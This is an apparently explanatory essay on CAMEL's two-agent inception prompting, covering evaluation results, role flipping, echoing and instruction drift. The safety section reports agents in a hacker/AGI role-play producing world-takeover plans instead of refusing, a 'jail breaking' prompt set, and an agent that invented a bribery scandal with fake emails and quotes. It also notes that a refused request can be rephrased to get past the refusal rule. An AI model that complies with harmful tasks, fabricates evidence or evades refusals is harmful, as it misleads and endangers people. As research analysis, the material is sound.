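*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined the questions an agent asks before it starts a programming task. It found that performance often leveled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the person increased. Some questions were impossible for the person to answer. This is a particular problem for CAMEL, because the person giving it a task typically knows nothing about trading and couldn't choose between two brokers' software, though they could say how much money they are willing to lose. The useful questions are probably about goals and limits, and the agents can settle most of the technical ones between themselves.

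### Fidelity and safety

Even agents that understood the person perfectly could do harm, because the person might want something harmful. Fidelity, or doing what the person intends, is therefore different from safety. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) makes a similar distinction between unintended harm caused by mistakes of a system's designers and malicious use by people. A trading bot that gambles away a cautious person's savings lacks fidelity, while one that defrauds other investors because its owner wants it to has fidelity but isn't safe.

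CAMEL's refusal rule is a safety measure that requires the assistant to decline instructions for moral or legal reasons, so in some cases the assistant must depart from what the person wants. The other rules about the task are meant to make the agents complete it, whatever it is.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the danger when they generated a "Misalignment" dataset alongside their ordinary conversations. They describe it as a simulation of "possible malicious applications". In their published example, the idea was to take control of the world, and the two roles were a hacker and an artificial general intelligence. The task specifier added detail to the idea, as it had for the trading bot. The AI user then gave instructions one at a time, and the assistant answered with plans instead of refusing.

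The dataset shows that the method works the same way for harmful tasks as for harmless ones. Fixed roles, a detailed task and a steady exchange of instructions and solutions are useful to anyone with a goal. Better ways of keeping agents to their task will therefore also help people with bad intentions, unless something else makes the agents refuse.

These conversations don't show that the ordinary refusal rule failed, because CAMEL-AI's *misalignment.py* (2023) contains a separate set of prompts for them, including one for "jail breaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers also had a model invent the malicious tasks, which they then assigned to the agents. The agents only wrote text, so we don't know whether any of their plans would have worked. To find out how much the refusal rule helps, researchers would have to give agents the same harmful tasks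 under the ordinary prompt, with and without the rule, and count the refusals.

In the ordinary prompt, only the assistant has a duty to decline certain instructions. Nothing in the task specifier's prompt discourages it from working out a harmful idea in detail. The AI user's prompt mentions the assistant's duty but doesn't tell the AI user to avoid giving such instructions.

The rule also applies to single instructions, and a harmful project can consist of steps that each look innocent. The assistant's system prompt contains the whole task, which should help it recognize the project's purpose, but only if the task description accurately reflects that purpose. If the assistant refuses, the AI user's prompt still requires it to keep giving instructions until the task is complete, and the AI user can rephrase the refused request.

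## Whether cooperating agents produce better results

Inception prompting is worth the trouble only if two agents do better work than one model answering a single request. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 and reported a large advantage for the agents. In later experiments, which controlled more carefully for the amount of computation, the advantage depended heavily on the task.

### The original evaluation

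Li and colleagues picked 100 tasks at random from their AI Society dataset and 100 from Code, a similar dataset about programming. For each task, they compared the agents' work with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind both agents. A conversation of up to 40 messages is hard to compare with a single answer, so they had GPT-4, a stronger model, condense each conversation into one solution. This also removed the "Solution:" and "Next request" labels that would have shown which text came from the agents.

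Human participants then saw the two solutions side by side, without knowing their origin, and voted for the better one or a draw. They cast 453 votes. They voted only on AI Society tasks because people find it hard to assess code without running it. GPT-4 also judged solutions from both datasets.

| Tasks | Judge | Agents won | Single answer won | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
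| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

People and GPT-4 both preferred the agents overall, and Li and colleagues call their judgments highly aligned. But excluding draws, people preferred the agents 88% of the time and GPT-4 only 76%.

The main problem with this comparison is that GPT-4 rewrote the agents' work but not the single answer. A stronger model that condenses a conversation can remove repetition, fill gaps and correct mistakes, such as the two functions in the trading bot that had the same name. The voters may have been comparing GPT-4's writing with gpt-3.5-turbo's. Having GPT-4 rewrite both solutions would have made the test fairer. GPT-4 may also have favored its own style when judging, although the human votes suggest that this wasn't the main reason the agents won.

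The agents also used much more computation. A full-length conversation takes 40 model calls, plus the summary, while the single answer took one. With similar computation, gpt-3.5-turbo could have revised its answer several times, or written many answers and picked the best. The result therefore doesn't show whether cooperation helped or whether any extra work would have done the same, though someone who just wants a good solution may not care where the improvement came from.

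The voters also didn't judge whether a solution matched a person's intention, because a model had invented the tasks. A long, detailed solution could win even if it included features nobody had asked for.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the inception prompt, because no version had two agents talking without it. Li and colleagues tried removing the fixed opening and ending of the assistant's replies, but that experiment concerned flake replies and how conversations ended. The votes therefore support only the conclusion that two gpt-3.5-turbo agents with GPT-4 as their editor usually beat one unedited gpt-3.5-turbo answer.

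### The same prompts in *Mindstorms*

Two of CAMEL's authors ran the method again for *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*. In one conversation, agents playing a Python programmer and a game developer designed dice games. The paper gives no scores for this experiment and describes the results as preliminary, but concludes that the agents can cooperate in their roles and solve sophisticated tasks.

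In its other example, a warning about misuse, an "Intelligent Agent" and a gossip columnist had to find scandals involving a hypothetical politician called John. The assistant invented a bribery scheme, claimed to have emails and financial records that proved it, and made up a quote from a political analyst. Each reply ended with "Next request", as the prompt required. The conversation was orderly and productive, but everything in it was false, so good cooperation between agents is poor evidence that their work is good.

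The paper did measure improvements in groups whose members had different abilities. Two language models answered questions about pictures by questioning three vision models and combining their answers. This group scored 67.4%, compared with 60.3% for the best single system in the comparison, and accuracy rose as the researchers added vision models. CAMEL's two agents shared a model and a task description, so they had no such difference in abilities.

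### ChatDev's scores

Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with two other systems for writing software. GPT-Engineer uses one agent and writes the program in a single step. MetaGPT uses several agents with assigned roles, but they follow fixed instructions written by human experts instead of discussing the work. All three ran on ChatGPT-3.5. The tasks came from a new collection of 1,200 software descriptions that a model drafted from real examples and people then refined.

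The researchers scored each program on completeness (no unfinished placeholder code), executability (whether it ran) and consistency with the request. They multiplied the three scores to get an overall quality score.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.5022 | 0.3583 | 0.7887 | 0.1419 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 0.4834 | 0.4145 | 0.7601 | 0.1523 | 29,279 |
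| ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 | 22,949 |

ChatDev's quality score is about 2.8 times GPT-Engineer's. Because quality is a product, we can split this ratio into its three parts, in the order of the table:

1.1 × 2.5 × 1.02 ≈ 2.8

Almost all of the lead therefore comes from executability. Most of the advantage over GPT-Engineer was present before the agents had reviewed the code or ChatDev had tested it, which it does by running each program and giving the agents the error messages. When Qian and colleagues stopped the process after the first draft of the code, 77% of the programs ran, and when they stopped it before testing, 81% did. The early advantage may have come from the design discussion or from the starting prompts.

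ChatDev used about three times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer and took 148 seconds per program, compared with GPT-Engineer's 16. Qian and colleagues think the extra tokens and time are worthwhile because the agents produce more code, which may make the software more functional. The comparison with MetaGPT favors ChatDev more, because MetaGPT used even more tokens and scored much lower.

Of these measures, consistency comes closest to measuring fidelity, though only coarsely. ChatDev leads GPT-Engineer on it by just 0.0134, the only lead in the table that Qian and colleagues don't mark as statistically significant. The agents' programs were much more likely to run, but there is no clear sign that they were closer to what the person had asked for.

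In direct comparisons, people preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's 90% of the time and to MetaGPT's 88% of the time. GPT-4 chose ChatDev's programs less often, 77% of the time over GPT-Engineer's and 57% over MetaGPT's. As in CAMEL's evaluation, these percentages measure which solution the judges preferred.

### What ChatDev lost without its roles

Qian and colleagues also removed the role descriptions from all the agents' system prompts. This reduced quality more than any other change they tried:

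| Measure | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.5600 | 0.5400 |
| Executability | 0.8800 | 0.5800 |
| Consistency | 0.8021 | 0.7385 |
| Quality | 0.3953 | 0.2212 |

Removing the role descriptions from ChatDev's agents lowered consistency by 0.0636, nearly five times ChatDev's lead over GPT-Engineer. Assigning roles may not account for the whole drop, because the descriptions contained more than job titles. One told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another described a careful reviewer who looked for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments were more general and led to fewer changes.

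These descriptions are partly instructions about what to build and what to check. A prompt such as "write a graphical interface and look for bugs", with no mention of a programmer or a reviewer, might have worked just as well. Qian and colleagues didn't test one, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing the roles and how much from removing the instructions.

### One agent or several, with the same budget

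By 2025 researchers had many multi-agent systems to compare, but each had its own code, settings and scoring. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt more than 20 of them in shared code and tested the general-purpose ones on ten sets of questions about mathematics, science, medicine and programming. Changing only the scoring rule moved one system's accuracy in mathematics from 79.0%, when a model judged the answers, to 25.6%, under a rigid text-matching rule.

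MASLab includes CAMEL, but its main results don't include a score for it. The most similar system with a score is AutoGen, which also centers on a conversation between a user agent and an assistant agent. AutoGen did worse than the underlying model working alone, averaging 53.8% against 58.9% with Meta's Llama 3.3 and 57.6% against 62.1% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The largest losses were in programming. Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer gave scores of 61.6% with Llama and 63.8% with Qwen.

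Huang, Ye and colleagues also tested OWL, a newer role-playing system that CAMEL's first author helped create, on tasks that require tools such as web search. OWL did better than a single model without tools, but the researchers' own, simpler method, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool, did better still with fewer than half the tokens. Tool errors caused 45% of OWL's failures, so the conversation between its agents did not cause all of them.

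The broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same prompts and tools, and matched the computing budgets of single agents and teams. They tested four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the program joins their results. In a centralized team, one agent divides up the work and combines the answers. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task as equals. A hybrid team has both a coordinating agent and discussion among its members.

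CAMEL most resembles the centralized team, because the AI user directs the work. The table shows how that arrangement and the best of the four teams changed the score relative to a single agent:

| Task | Single agent's score | Centralized team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
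| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%. Individual results ranged from −70.0% to +80.8%, so the average is nearly useless for predicting a particular case.

The transcripts help to explain the differences. In financial analysis, one agent can study the news while others examine company filings and operations, and the director then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralized team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary, and the agents used up their budget on messages about the task.

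CAMEL's AI user gives one instruction at a time to a single assistant, so its agents can't work on different parts of a task simultaneously, which was the advantage that helped most in financial analysis. CAMEL could still benefit if the AI user checked the assistant's work, and Kim and colleagues found that checking matters. Independent teams, whose agents never check each other's results, succeeded on 37.0% of tasks overall, while centralized teams succeeded on 46.3%. But a single agent succeeded on 46.6%, so checking mostly made up for the disadvantages of using a team.

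They also concluded that once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, adding agents helps little or does harm. Newer models pass that threshold on more kinds of work, which would leave fewer uses for a team on the same budget. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. It correctly predicted 94% of the cases in the software-repair and command-line tests. But the term for diminishing returns in their statistical model was no longer significant once they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The command-line tasks also fit poorly, since the single agent scored only 34.4% and the centralized team still did much worse.

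Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams for web research. In all three companies' model families, a weak director with strong workers did better than a strong director with weak workers. This matters for anyone choosing models for CAMEL's current library, since the intuitive choice is to have the best model direct the work and a cheaper one carry it out. A weak AI user might still be a poor choice for inception prompting, where the AI user also has to interpret the task and decide when it is finished.

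### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and *Z* the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the agents produce *Z* from *C*, we can write *Z* = *g*(*C*). A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then says:

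*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, and a summary often contains less. An ideal single agent could write the same messages for itself and ignore the rest of the material, so it can do at least as well as the team.

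How much this argument applies to inception prompting depends on what the agents can read. CAMEL's agents both see the whole conversation, so they lose little information except any private reasoning that a partner leaves out of its messages. ChatDev discards the discussion at the end of each phase, so it loses more. The argument also assumes that a model makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. A team that selects the relevant parts of a long or confusing text could beat a single agent that has the whole text but overlooks those parts.

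The researchers tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. One team had assigned roles: two solvers, an agent that extracted facts and a skeptic. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and this team 38.1%. With 10,000 tokens, they were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. The team was clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

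Tran and Kiela then damaged the text the agents had to read. A team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent when random words replaced 70% of the text, but not when they replaced 30%. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead without reversing it.

On questions that only one side got right, the single agent tended to succeed by staying close to the wording of the question, while the team explored more possibilities and sometimes drifted away from what the question required. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the team alone on 72. The team's wider search found answers that the single agent missed, but it lost more correct answers than it gained.

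These were short factual questions without tools, quite different from building a trading bot. Still, these results and those from Kim and colleagues give little reason to expect a second agent to improve the work when one agent has the same budget and the steps must happen in order. A second agent is more promising when the work can be divided, when the agents have different tools or knowledge, or when the text is too confusing for one agent. A person may also choose inception prompting to save their own time, but none of these experiments compared it with a person guiding a model through the task.

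### Whether a role makes a model more accurate

CAMEL gives the AI user the role of a stock trader because the person lacks a trader's knowledge. But a role description can at best make a model use more of what it has already learned.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested roles in the system prompts of four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that prompts with a role did no better than prompts without one. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results improved accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. A person using CAMEL has to choose the roles before the work starts, so they can't rely on finding the right ones.

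Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found somewhat better results for expert roles, which usually either helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in the role description reduced performance by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. The researchers tried several ways to make models ignore such details, but these worked only for the largest and most capable models. Adding a name, a hometown and a hobby to make a stock-trader agent more lifelike may therefore make it worse at its job.

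Giving a model a role affects the style of its answers more clearly than their quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles. Overall differences in quality were small. Answers written in a role seemed more expert, structured and professional, but they were also harder to read and less direct. Roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, where such structure is useful in itself.

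This is a problem for a method intended for people without expertise, who will probably trust advice more if it sounds professional. The same effect could influence votes like those in CAMEL's evaluation, although GPT-4's rewriting would have changed the style of the agents' answers too. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* used models as judges, so its expertise scores also reflect how expert the answers sounded.

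The role studies tested single models answering questions, so they don't show that roles are useless in a conversation between agents. In such a conversation, roles also settle who gives instructions and who carries them out, and two agents need some such arrangement even if it makes neither more accurate. ChatDev's results suggest that a role description should focus on the agent's duties. "Check that no trade risks more than the agreed amount" gives an agent something definite to do, whereas "you are a world-class stock trader" may change little besides the agent's tone.

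## Keeping to an assigned role

Roles can divide the work between two agents only while both agents keep to them.

### Role flipping, repetition and echoing

Suppose the AI user, playing a stock trader, tells the AI assistant, playing a Python programmer, to write a function that reads share prices. The conversation can go wrong in several ways.

In role flipping, the trader asks for a function, but the programmer replies, "Now write a rule for choosing which shares to buy," and the trader writes one. Both agents have to switch roles for this to happen, because a trader that ignored the request and asked for the function again would still be giving the instructions.

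In repetition, the programmer replies by repeating its instruction, "Write a function that reads share prices." Neither agent has taken over the other's role, but the function is still unwritten after another round.

In echoing, an agent takes on its partner's identity. For example, after the programmer writes the function correctly, the trader might answer, "I've added the function to your program. Is there anything else I can help you with?" The trader now sounds like the programmer, although it hasn't followed an instruction or copied its partner's words. Echoing can happen even if the programmer stays in its role throughout.

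A program can catch repetition by comparing two messages, and many role flips by looking for "Instruction:" where "Solution:" should be. Detecting echoing usually takes a person or another model, because it depends on what the message means.

Li and colleagues saw role flipping and repetition in conversations between gpt-3.5-turbo agents, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how often either happened. We therefore can't tell how much the command "Never flip roles!" helped, especially since their program also ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction.

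### Early studies of identity drift

Researchers first measured identity changes in casual conversation rather than during tasks. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, taken from a psychology experiment with people. After every 12 themes, the agents answered questionnaires about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The researchers then checked which of 40 traits had changed.

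The researchers tested nine models without assigning them a persona (a description of who the model should be). In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 23 traits showed no significant change in the smallest model, compared with 6 and 7 in the two larger ones. The researchers concluded that larger models drift more. But the larger models invented details about their lives, which influenced their later answers, while the small ones often replied that they were AIs, which left them little personality to drift from.

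Assigning a persona didn't reliably make a model's traits more stable. GPT-4o kept five traits stable without a persona, and two or six with one, depending on the type of persona. The largest Llama model kept seven stable without a persona, and 10 or 16 with one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites another early result, from Baltaji and colleagues, that encouraging agents to debate made their personas less stable.

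These studies have limited relevance to inception prompting, because a programmer agent could give different answers about friendship after 36 themes and still write code when the trader asks for it.

### Customers who talk like sellers

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied roles that matter for a task by having a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each agent's system prompt contained its identity, instructions and a private scoring rule. In the hotel version, the customer wanted a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar below that limit. The hotel agent gained points for profit. Each agent had its own tools and could read the other's messages but not its tool results or reasoning.

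The researchers combined 22 versions of the customer with three sellers, which gave 66 configurations. The customers used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some of them at several reasoning levels. They ran more than 2,500 conversations. The researchers varied the customer more than the seller because they had noticed that customers echoed more often.

In one conversation, the hotel agent offered a room with late checkout for $160. The customer replied it had saved the offer and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". In another, a supplier said it had no details about some battery cells, and the customer, running on OpenAI's o3, wrote a sales proposal for 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

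GPT-4o judged each conversation, using a description of the two roles, and reported whether an agent had echoed, which one, and in which message. People who couldn't see its verdicts reviewed 150 conversations and agreed with it 91.1% of the time. Errors of this size matter little for a model that echoes in most conversations, but they could account for much of a rate near 5%. GPT-4o also found less echoing than other judges did. On a shared sample, it found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38.3% to 46.2%. The differences between customers are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

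Overall, the rates ranged from 5% to 70% by model. Some of them also depended heavily on what the agents were trading:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

The two small Llama models echoed less than several much larger ones, but the larger of the two did slightly better. Size alone therefore explains little, and the researchers think training matters more.

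Reasoning before each message helped only slightly. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. More reasoning made no difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. The researchers read the available reasoning and found that the agents rarely checked whether a message suited their role.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, where a turn is one agent's message together with any tool use before it. CAMEL allows 20 rounds, which is long enough for its agents to reach that point. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer (9.6 turns compared with 8.7), but this doesn't prove that length causes echoing, since a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to echo. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which echoed least, tended to start earlier, around turns 3 and 4.

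### Why finished tasks hid the problem

Shekkizhar and colleagues judged only conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were 93.2% of all runs. A developer who checked only whether the agents had booked a room would therefore have missed every case of echoing the researchers counted. Because the study left out failed negotiations, its results can't show whether echoing makes failure more likely.

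The study also doesn't measure how much harm echoing does. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer started talking like a salesman and offered to "include" the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer accepted. The mistake saved the customer $1,000. In another case, the customer repeated the hotel's confirmation after the booking was complete. The judge counted a harmless line like this the same way as the o3 agent's sales proposal.

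Some of these agents may also have confused their partner with the person they served. The customer's prompt told it to book a room "on behalf of a human", so in a sense it was an assistant too. A message like "your reservation is confirmed" would make sense if the agent were reporting back to that human. In one reasoning trace, a customer running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to give the booking details "back to the user", although it was talking to the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't distinguish this confusion from cases where the customer takes on the hotel's identity. The same confusion could arise in inception prompting, where each agent receives its partner's messages labeled "user".

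### Whether a stronger prompt is enough

CAMEL's defense against role loss is firm wording at the start. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this approach by giving the agents three versions of their identity and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged:

- The minimal version only named the role, as in "You are a customer agent."
- The behavioral version added what the role involved. The hotel customer should act like someone who needs a room and is looking for the best value.
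- The identity-boundary version also told the customer whose side it was on. It represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success, revenue or occupancy.

Echoing persisted with all three versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73%, and the results for OpenAI's models were mixed. The researchers conclude that better wording can reduce echoing but can't eliminate it, and they compare it to hallucination, which also persists when a model is prompted to be accurate. They suspect the cause lies in training, since echoing also persisted when the task and reasoning effort changed.

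The evidence that wording alone is insufficient is strong for the most susceptible models, but weaker as a test of CAMEL's particular wording. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their strictest version as an instruction not to adopt the partner's role or language, but the hotel prompt they published contains no such ban. It only tells the customer what to care about. CAMEL's "Never flip roles!" is a direct prohibition, and a list of forbidden phrases would be more direct still. These might work better, although a model that ignores three descriptions of its role could easily ignore another instruction.

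### When the agents share a goal

CAMEL's agents are supposed to share an interest in the task, while a customer and a seller want different prices. Perhaps agents echo because they are trained to be agreeable and a negotiation requires them to resist each other. If so, these rates would overstate the risk of echoing under inception prompting.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested a medical consultation, the closest of their settings to cooperation. The doctor agent earned points for thorough care, and the patient agent for getting its concerns addressed and understanding the advice. Most models never echoed, but GPT-5 did in 2% of conversations, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15–18%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%, well above its 11.5% average in the negotiations. In one example, the patient interpreted its own test results for the doctor, saying "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd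 like".

The lower rates support the objection to some extent, but the researchers think a doctor's recognized authority and greater knowledge may explain them by keeping the roles apart. CAMEL's roles are less clearly separated in this way, since the trader and the programmer are both experts. The judge's task is also harder in a consultation, because a patient can legitimately discuss medical facts.

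A later experiment found frequent echoing without any conflict of interest. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) paired a "client" seeking advice with a "responder" who chatted with it like a peer. They tried GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations of the two roles. With ordinary conversation histories, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations, depending on the combination. In one conversation, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later the client offered emotional support, and the responder thanked it.

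Luo and Laban then changed only how the program presented the history. It recorded who had written each message and, before an agent replied, labelled that agent's own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner". If *C* is the client, *R* the responder and φ the rule for labelling messages, the two views are:

φ_C(*C*) = self, φ_C(*R*) = partner

φ_R(*R*) = self, φ_R(*C*) = partner

With these labels, the reviewers found no echoing in any combination. The model that Luo and Laban used as a judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations, which is another reason to be careful with low rates from automatic judges.

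The researchers suspect that ordinary labels can conflict with an agent's point of view, leading it to treat its partner's words as text to continue. They group CAMEL with systems that just join the messages, but CAMEL's program already gives the two agents mirrored labels. The highest rates in this experiment therefore probably overstate the risk for CAMEL. Still, the result shows that mislabeling the messages can make agents lose their roles, however good the prompts are.

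### The pull of the assistant role

In *Echoing*, agents playing customers dropped their role more often than agents playing sellers, which Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute to training. Developers train chat models to provide a service, which is much closer to a seller's job than a customer's. CAMEL's AI user has a role like the customer's, because it has to make requests and leave the work to its partner.

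In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model playing a person would stay in that role. The model asked a multiple-choice question, and its partner replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. Ordinary chat models returned to the assistant role and tried to answer their own question in roughly 20–60% of 2,000 such conversations. GPT-4o, the better assistant, did so more often (about 61%) than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (20%).

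This happened in the model's second message, long before echoing began on average in the negotiations, so it evidently doesn't take a long conversation if the partner asks for help. The test was stricter than CAMEL would require, though. In CAMEL, a trader agent that answers a programmer's question about share prices is using knowledge it is supposed to have, and it leaves its role when it starts doing the programmer's work.

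Naous and colleagues also trained models on messages that people had written to chatbots. These models stayed in the role 91–94% of the time. But they also learned to make vague and incomplete requests, as people do, so they aren't an obvious replacement for CAMEL's AI user, which needs to keep to the person's side of the conversation while writing clearer instructions than most people would.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a trace of the role inside a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the point of view of the person and once from that of the assistant. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and subtracted one set from the other. If *h*(*d*, role) is the activation for conversation *d*, the difference is:

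*v* = average over *d* of [*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant)]

The result, *v*, is a direction that corresponds to the person's side of a conversation. When the researchers pushed the model's activations in this direction, the model wrote shorter and more casual requests. They also measured how strongly *v* appeared in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages in which the model played a person. *v* weakened as the conversations went on, with all four prompts they used. Adding facts such as age and occupation made *v* stronger on average but also made it decline more steeply.

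This suggests that the instruction to play the person's part gradually loses influence to the assistant role the model learned in training, which could explain what the other researchers saw. The evidence is indirect, because the strength of the signal correlated only moderately (0.43) with how closely the model's behavior resembled that of real people, and Jeong and colleagues did not test whether the signal's decline causes echoing.

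These findings suggest that CAMEL's AI user needs at least as much attention as its AI assistant. Li and colleagues worried mainly about an assistant that starts giving orders, but an AI user that starts offering help can be harder to notice, particularly if the assistant politely accepts.

### Repeating the role during the conversation

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried two repairs. In the more successful one, each agent had to fill in a short description of its role at every turn, then write its message in a separate field. The program passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9% in the 24 configurations tested, which used GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out Gemini because it couldn't combine tools with this format, so they don't know whether the repair would help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that echoed most.

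The repair probably works because the agent writes its role just before its message, whereas the system prompt may be thousands of words away. It also fits inception prompting well, because the starting prompt can require the role field and the agents then remind themselves without anyone adding to the conversation. CAMEL's "Instruction:" and "Solution:" labels may have a similar effect, although they name the kind of message, not the agent writing it.

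The other repair, identity refresh, made the problem worse. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of an agent's identity to the end of its last message in the history. The agents treated the reminders as their own words and began to reproduce them. In one conversation, a customer agent confirmed the booking as if it worked for the hotel, then printed a heading about reasserting its identity and the sentence "You are a customer agent." The reminder came after the agent had lost its role and did not restore it.

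The failure may have more to do with where the researchers put the reminder than with reminders in general. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) put it in a temporary outside message that the agent could read for only one reply and its partner never saw. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models regularly rated the student's symptoms to see whether they had changed.

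Compared with no intervention, repeating the complete persona reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt reduced it by 22–27%. Waiting until the student had drifted before sending either one worked no better than sending it on a fixed schedule. The best method reduced drift by 87%. It used another model to compare the student's recent behavior with the original ratings and write a specific correction. None of the methods eliminated drift, so newer models still have the problem, at least with this kind of role.

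The 87% figure probably overstates how well the specific corrections work. The correcting model received the student's scores on all 18 symptoms, and the researchers measured drift on the same 18, so the corrections could target exactly what was measured. A program watching CAMEL's agents would have no such list, but it could still give a specific correction, such as "You are the trader, so ask the programmer for the function instead of writing it." That would give the AI user more information than repeating "Never flip roles!"

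## Keeping to instructions as the conversation grows

An agent can keep its role and still stop following its other instructions. In the trading-bot conversation, the AI assistant remained a programmer throughout but twice left out the required "Next request". Two omissions in 14 rounds could be chance. Instruction drift is a gradual decline, so researchers have to test the same rule at several points in many conversations to find it.

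An agent can also drift from one instruction while still following the others. For example, it may keep to its assigned role but use bullet points after being told not to. This differs from echoing, in which the agent loses track of its own role and repeats its partner.

### Two chatbots with different instructions

Most later work on instruction drift starts from an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. (Kenneth Li of Harvard, the first author, is not the Li who led CAMEL.) They gave two copies of the same chat model different system prompts and passed each one's replies to the other for eight rounds, as in CAMEL but without a shared task. For example, one agent might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to respond with lots of joy, while they chatted about a topic such as celebrity culture.

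To test the French speaker in a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the French speaker answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case with a language detector. The conversation continued from the original message, so the probes couldn't remind the agent of its instructions. The researchers wrote 100 such system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Because code did the scoring, the results, unlike the echoing rates, don't depend on another model's judgment.

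In 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on, and began to follow its partner's. It had never seen that prompt, so it must have picked up the behavior from its partner's messages. The decline also appeared when the partner had no system prompt, so conflicting instructions weren't the whole cause. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version of the model that CAMEL used, followed its prompt better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

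Some of the probes tempted agents to break their instructions. The joyful agent, for example, had to describe its most disappointing experience. The instructions also had nothing to do with the conversation, whereas most of CAMEL's rules concern the agents' work. Picking up a partner's instructions might do less harm in CAMEL because both agents have the same task. But their formats are opposite, so an assistant that starts to write "Instruction:" because its partner does is starting to flip roles.

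### Attention decay

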